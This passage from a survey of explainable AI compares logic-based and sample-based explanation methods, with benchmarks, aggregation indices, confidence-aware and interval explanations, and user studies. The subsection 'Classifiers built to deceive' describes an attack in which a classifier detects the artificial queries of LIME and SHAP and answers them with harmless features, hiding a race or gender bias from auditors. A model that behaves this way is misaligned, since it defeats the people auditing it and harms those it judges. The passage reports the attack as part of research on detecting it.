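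The benchmark includes a new tool, B-ReX, which adapts ReX's method of masking and subdividing blocks from images to tables. ReX subdivides blocks at random, but B-ReX uses its earlier estimates to choose where to subdivide them, to examine the important variables more closely.

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how two explanations distribute importance over the variables. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The results for formulae with ten variables were:

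| Method | Needs the network's internals | Monotone | Non-monotone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-ReX | no | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | yes | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Saliency | yes | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | no | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | no | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX had the lowest divergence at every size and for both kinds of formula. But the divergence is measured from responsibility, which only B-ReX estimates. Even for the lender, exact SHAP scores would diverge from the responsibilities. As shares of the total, the SHAP scores are 73%, 13% and 13%, while the responsibilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. The divergence is about 0.029 (with natural logarithms), although the ranking is correct.

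B-ReX may have had another advantage. It masks a variable by setting it to "unassigned", and the benchmark evaluates formulae with a logic that accepts this third value. In this logic, the lender's formula is true for an applicant with income, collateral and an unassigned guarantor, because the guarantor cannot change the result. One query therefore proves that income and collateral are sufficient. An ordinary classifier has no "unassigned" value, so a single query to it proves much less.

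The tools were also compared on how often their top-ranked variables exactly matched the relevant ones, and B-ReX did not always score highest. The formula $(x_1 \oplus x_2) \wedge (x_3 \oplus x_4)$, where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", is true if exactly one variable in each pair is true. On this formula, Saliency, which uses the network's gradients, matched the relevant variables in 77% of cases and DeepLift in 73%, compared with 64% for B-ReX and 54% for Shapley values. With a single "exclusive or", B-ReX matched them every time.

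Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the poor Shapley results to the assumption that each variable contributes additively. With "exclusive or", a true value can raise or lower the output depending on the other variable, which makes the estimates sensitive to sampling. Exact scores, however, would do well on this formula. When the first pair satisfies its half and the second pair does not, the formula is false. Changing $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone would make it true, so each has a responsibility of 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have none. If coin tosses set the unrevealed variables, the exact SHAP scores are −0.19 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and 0.06 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so ranking by absolute size correctly puts $x_3$ and $x_4$ first. In the remaining cases, all four variables have equal responsibility and equal SHAP scores. The tool's 54% is therefore probably due to how it estimated the scores with the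 library's default settings, rather than to a fault in their definition.

### A comparison on network security

Most comparisons so far come from researchers proposing a competing method. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) instead compares SHAP with an existing logic-based tool, VoTE-XAI, in three security applications for mobile networks. It cites earlier tests of logic-based attribution that used 7 to 60 features, and it aims for a more realistic setting.

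Its three criteria are sparsity (how few features an explanation names), stability and speed. These matter to an analyst who has to respond to an alarm, and applying them does not require treating one method's target as the right answer, as the Boolean benchmark does. However, they do not measure whether the named features caused the alarm, so an explanation that always named the same irrelevant feature would still be sparse and perfectly stable.

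## What logical explanations leave out

An abductive explanation gives feature values that guarantee a decision. It does not rank those values, give the model's confidence, or show similar cases. Feature scores, heat maps and examples convey some of this at a glance. Researchers have extended logical explanations to cover much of it, but most of these extensions need access to the model's internals or make the explanation longer.

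### One explanation out of several

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the approval has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. An applicant who sees only "age and purpose" cannot tell whether their credit score mattered, although it was enough for approval by itself.

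Showing every explanation works only if there are few of them, and even a small sample can have a million. Biradar and colleagues instead combine all the explanations of a decision into one score per feature. If $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the set of abductive explanations that contain feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in explanation $S$, their three scores are:

$$\text{Holler-Packel}_i = |\mathcal{M}_i| \qquad \text{Deegan-Packel}_i = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{M}_i} \frac{1}{|S|} \qquad \text{Responsibility}_i = \max_{S \in \mathcal{M}_i} \frac{1}{|S|}$$

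The Holler-Packel index scores a feature by counting the explanations that contain it. The Deegan-Packel index also counts these explanations but gives shorter ones more weight. The Responsibility index uses only the shortest of them. A feature that appears in no explanation scores zero on all three indices, but SHAP can give it a nonzero score.

The original lender's approval of (1,1,1) has two explanations, income with collateral and income with a guarantor.

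| Index | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Responsibility index does not reflect that income is necessary, so despite its name it differs from the degree of responsibility. In the education loan example, the Holler-Packel index fails to distinguish between the four features. It gives each a score of 1, while the other two indices give 1 to credit score and bank balance and 1/2 to age and purpose.

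Biradar and colleagues prove that such scores cannot be shares of a fixed total if a feature's score may depend only on the explanations that contain it, features in equivalent positions get equal scores, and irrelevant features get zero. Suppose the total must be 1. If a model copies one feature, that feature is the only explanation and must score 1. If a second model approves anyone with that feature or another one, an applicant with both has two explanations of one feature each. The first feature's explanations have not changed, so it must still score 1. The other feature is in an equivalent position, so it must also score 1, which makes the total 2. The scores from nuSHAP do add up to 1, but only because a feature's score can fall when an explanation without it appears.

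Like SHAP scores, these indices lose the structure of the explanations. Another lender might approve anyone with an income, and anyone with both collateral and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, the Deegan-Packel scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the same as for the original lender, but this applicant could lose their income and still get the loan.

### Classifiers built to deceive

Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on classifiers that hide a bias from LIME and SHAP, using an attack that Slack and co-authors published in 2020. Each classifier classifies realistic inputs by race or gender alone. A detector picks out inputs that look artificial, and for those the classifier uses harmless features. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial queries, so the harmless features seem to matter most.

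The table gives the share of test cases in which each method ranked race or gender first, including ties.

| Data and target of the attack | LIME or SHAP | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending risk, LIME | 0% | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Reoffending risk, SHAP | 42% | 95% | 87% | 87% |
| German credit, LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, SHAP | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

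Ties make the Responsibility index look better than it is. In the first row, it also ranked a harmless feature first in 60% of cases, so race shared first place at least half the time. Such ties can occur when race and the harmless features all favor the same class. Fixing all of them then guarantees that class, whichever part of the classifier determines the output, and every feature in the shortest explanation gets the same score.

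The test also compared methods with different access to the classifier. Finding every abductive explanation required the classifier itself, including its detector, while LIME and SHAP could only query it. An auditor without the model could compute the same indices from sample-based explanations. If the sample consisted of real rows, the detector would treat most of them as realistic, so the recorded answers would depend on race. Any errors in the sample-based explanations would still affect the indices.

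### How confident the model has to be

An abductive explanation guarantees the class, but it can cover inputs about which the model is nearly undecided. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, address this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. If the total $S$ is zero or more, the model predicts the positive class, and otherwise the negative one. Its confidence in the positive class is

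$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

so a total of 0 means 50% and a total of 3 means about 95%.

In their example, two trees separate one species of iris, Setosa, from the others. For one flower, the petal width alone guarantees the answer "Setosa". But the total can be −5 or −3, depending on the petal length, so the explanation covers some flowers that the model classifies with 99.3% confidence and others with 95.3%. Chagas and colleagues call the total closest to zero, here −3, the explanation's minimum confidence threshold.

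A modified version of the usual procedure, which releases one feature at a time, guarantees more confidence. Instead of only checking whether the class could change, the solver finds the weakest total that the released features allow. If this total falls short of the level the user has chosen, the feature being tested stays fixed. The user cannot demand more confidence than the model has in the instance itself, because the explanation always covers the instance.

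Chagas and colleagues explained 100 predictions of each class on four datasets. The table gives averages for the positive class. The stricter explanations had to preserve at least 75% of the instance's total.

| Data | Confidence in the instance | Ordinary explanation guarantees | Features | Stricter explanation guarantees | Features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telescope readings (MAGIC) | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
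| Income (Adult) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushrooms | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spam | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

For spam, the model was 92% confident on average, but the ordinary explanations guaranteed a confidence only slightly above 50%. Explanations with stronger guarantees were 44% longer for spam and more than twice as long for mushrooms. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because they compare it with the number of features in the dataset, and six more features are about 10% of the 57 in the spam data, but a reader would compare the explanations with each other. A stronger guarantee did not always require a longer explanation. Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of predictions had another explanation of the same size with a stronger guarantee.

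The method translates every path of every tree into logic, so it needs the model's internals. If an interface returns confidence levels, an outsider can find the lowest confidence among the recorded queries that meet a rule's conditions, but an unrecorded input may have a lower one. If the model's score is monotone, however, one query with all the released features at their lowest values gives the exact minimum confidence for a positive prediction.

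### From exact values to intervals

If a model judges a patient who is 1.82 m tall and weighs 90 kg to be at risk, an abductive explanation might consist of exactly those two values, so it would not apply to someone who is 1.81 m tall. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for explanations that give intervals, such as a height of 1.80 to 2.50 m and a weight of 90 to 150 kg. Every patient within both intervals must get the same prediction, and extending either interval must break this guarantee.

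Another of their examples is a model that predicts a high risk for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. Ages range from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the ordinary explanation consists of those two values. If ages and weights are whole numbers, it covers one of the 6,161 possible combinations. An explanation that uses intervals, with age from 60 to 80 and weight from 80 to 150 kg, covers 1,491.

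Intervals make contrastive explanations more useful too. An ordinary contrastive explanation shows only that a different age could have led to a low risk. With intervals, it can also show that the age has to be below 60. An interval of 20 to 65 would also meet the formal definition, since some ages in that range change the prediction, so Izza and colleagues look for the narrowest interval that includes every value that changes it.

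An abductive explanation can be extended in several ways. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 100, where each can be between 0 and 100, and an applicant has 60 of each. "Income at least 40 and savings at least 60" is a valid explanation that covers 24% of the possible combinations. "At least 50 of each" is also valid and covers 25%. Neither can be extended further. Izza and colleagues search for the explanation that covers the most, which they argue is the most likely to seem sensible to someone who sees only one.

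Their method encodes an ensemble of trees as a logic or integer-programming problem, so someone who can only query the model cannot use it. Anchors and LORE need only queries and also produce rules with ranges, but they don't guarantee that the ranges are free of counterexamples. For a monotone black box, the two-query test described earlier can also confirm a rule with ranges, with the rule's features set to the ends of their ranges.

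### Heat maps and examples

A list of several hundred pixel values would mean little to anyone, but ReX displays the pixels in its explanations as a picture. Like a heat map, this shows at a glance which part of the image mattered. Shading could also show each pixel's score on a measure like the Deegan-Packel index. However, neither a heat map nor a set of pixels identifies the property that the network responded to, such as the pattern on a wing.

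An example shows a whole similar case, which a rule with two conditions cannot do. A sample-based contrastive explanation includes an example, the recorded applicant whose different decision proves the explanation. It also names the features on which the two applicants differ, while a similar case alone leaves the reader to guess which features counted. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, showed some participants three similar loan applications. Eleven found the examples easy and quick to use, and eleven said the examples lacked detail or were hard to trust.

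### Predicting a model from rules or weights

In the user study that Ribeiro and colleagues published with Anchors in 2018, people predicted a model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort in some tasks when they had rules. Later studies had mixed results. One found that LIME helped people more than rules did, while a larger one found decision trees easier to interpret than a linear model.

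*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reviews these results and adds an experiment with 340 participants. Each participant studied a neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms by six attributes. Some saw a decision tree fitted to the network, others the weights of a linear model, and others a mixture. These explanations described the whole network and agreed with it on 90% of the cases shown. Participants predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, and in another 40 they tried to change its answer by altering one attribute. They could see the explanation in only some of the trials.

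The table gives the comparisons in which rules and weights clearly differed.

| Task | Data | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the answer, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer, explanation hidden | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked better when people could look at the tree and the data had sharp, non-additive patterns, as the mushroom data did. Weights worked better when people had to rely on memory or find a change, at least for wine, where the attributes' effects were closer to additive. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy to 63.9% on both datasets, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier interview study, participants said they forgot thresholds or mixed them up.

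The poor results for changing the answer may also be due to people relying on the tree's thresholds. People who had seen the tree made smaller changes, probably just enough to cross a threshold they remembered, but the network's own boundary was often somewhere else. An explanation with proven intervals would not have this fault, so the result is stronger evidence against imitation trees than against rules in general.

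Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people reason with these explanations. For wine, the model predicted 9.1 seconds for following the tree and 11.1 seconds for judging the weights by eye, but these times are simulated. The participants were a select group, because another 300 people had failed a simple comprehension test.

### Making a decision with an explanation

Predicting a model's output is a different task from making a good decision with the model's help. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to approve or refuse eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw the same information plus either similar cases, SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors or a set of counterfactuals. The model was wrong about three of the eight applications, so someone who understood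 it perfectly and always followed it would have scored only 62.5%.

No explanation improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold of p = 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP (p = 0.035). An exploratory analysis also suggested that counterfactuals helped, although participants found them harder to understand than SHAP scores. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve said they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning.

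The model's confidence had a much clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that participants followed the prediction were about 3.4 times as great, and they found the decisions easier. People therefore use the model's confidence, which a rule about the class omits, whether or not that confidence is justified.

It is less clear that explanations change people's confidence in their own decisions. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared feature importance, rules and counterfactuals in software that forecasts the outcomes of business processes. None of the three significantly changed participants' confidence. Rules balanced satisfaction and simplicity, while counterfactuals seemed to improve performance but reduce both.

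According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rules and examples often made users rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. Making a rule faithful to the model doesn't prevent this, because a faithful rule reproduces the model's mistakes.

### Correct explanations and understood ones

An explanation can be true of the model and still mislead a reader. Someone who reads that their income and collateral guaranteed their loan's approval may conclude that they needed the collateral, although a guarantor would have been enough instead.

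*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) directly tested the link between correctness and understanding, though with heat maps rather than rules. In an online experiment, participants predicted how a model would classify a series of measurements over time. The heat map highlighted either the stretch that decided the class or a stretch that overlapped it only partly. With an overlap of 70% or 55%, participants did little better than chance. But making the heat map more correct did not always improve their predictions, and only some participants predicted well even when it was fully correct. Some of those who did still described the model's rule incorrectly.

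Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a person could state the reason for a decision, which an applicant needs to contest it. A rule states that reason in words, but people may need practice to use it. *XALIGN* (2026) reports a small evaluation of a tool that displays feature scores alongside rules. Participants found the scores fairly easy to read but had more trouble relating them to the rules, especially a meteorology expert who knew little about explanation methods. All of them also said the tool made clear which features were important but not why the model had made a particular prediction, because the features interacted.

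Long explanations are also harder for people to use. The 2025 survey cites a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and co-authors with 100 people, in which explanations that were longer or repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. Guarantees tend to make explanations longer. The stricter spam explanations, for example, averaged 19 conditions. An auditor can check a rule that long with software, but a person whose email went missing would probably find a rule with three conditions and a few known exceptions more useful.
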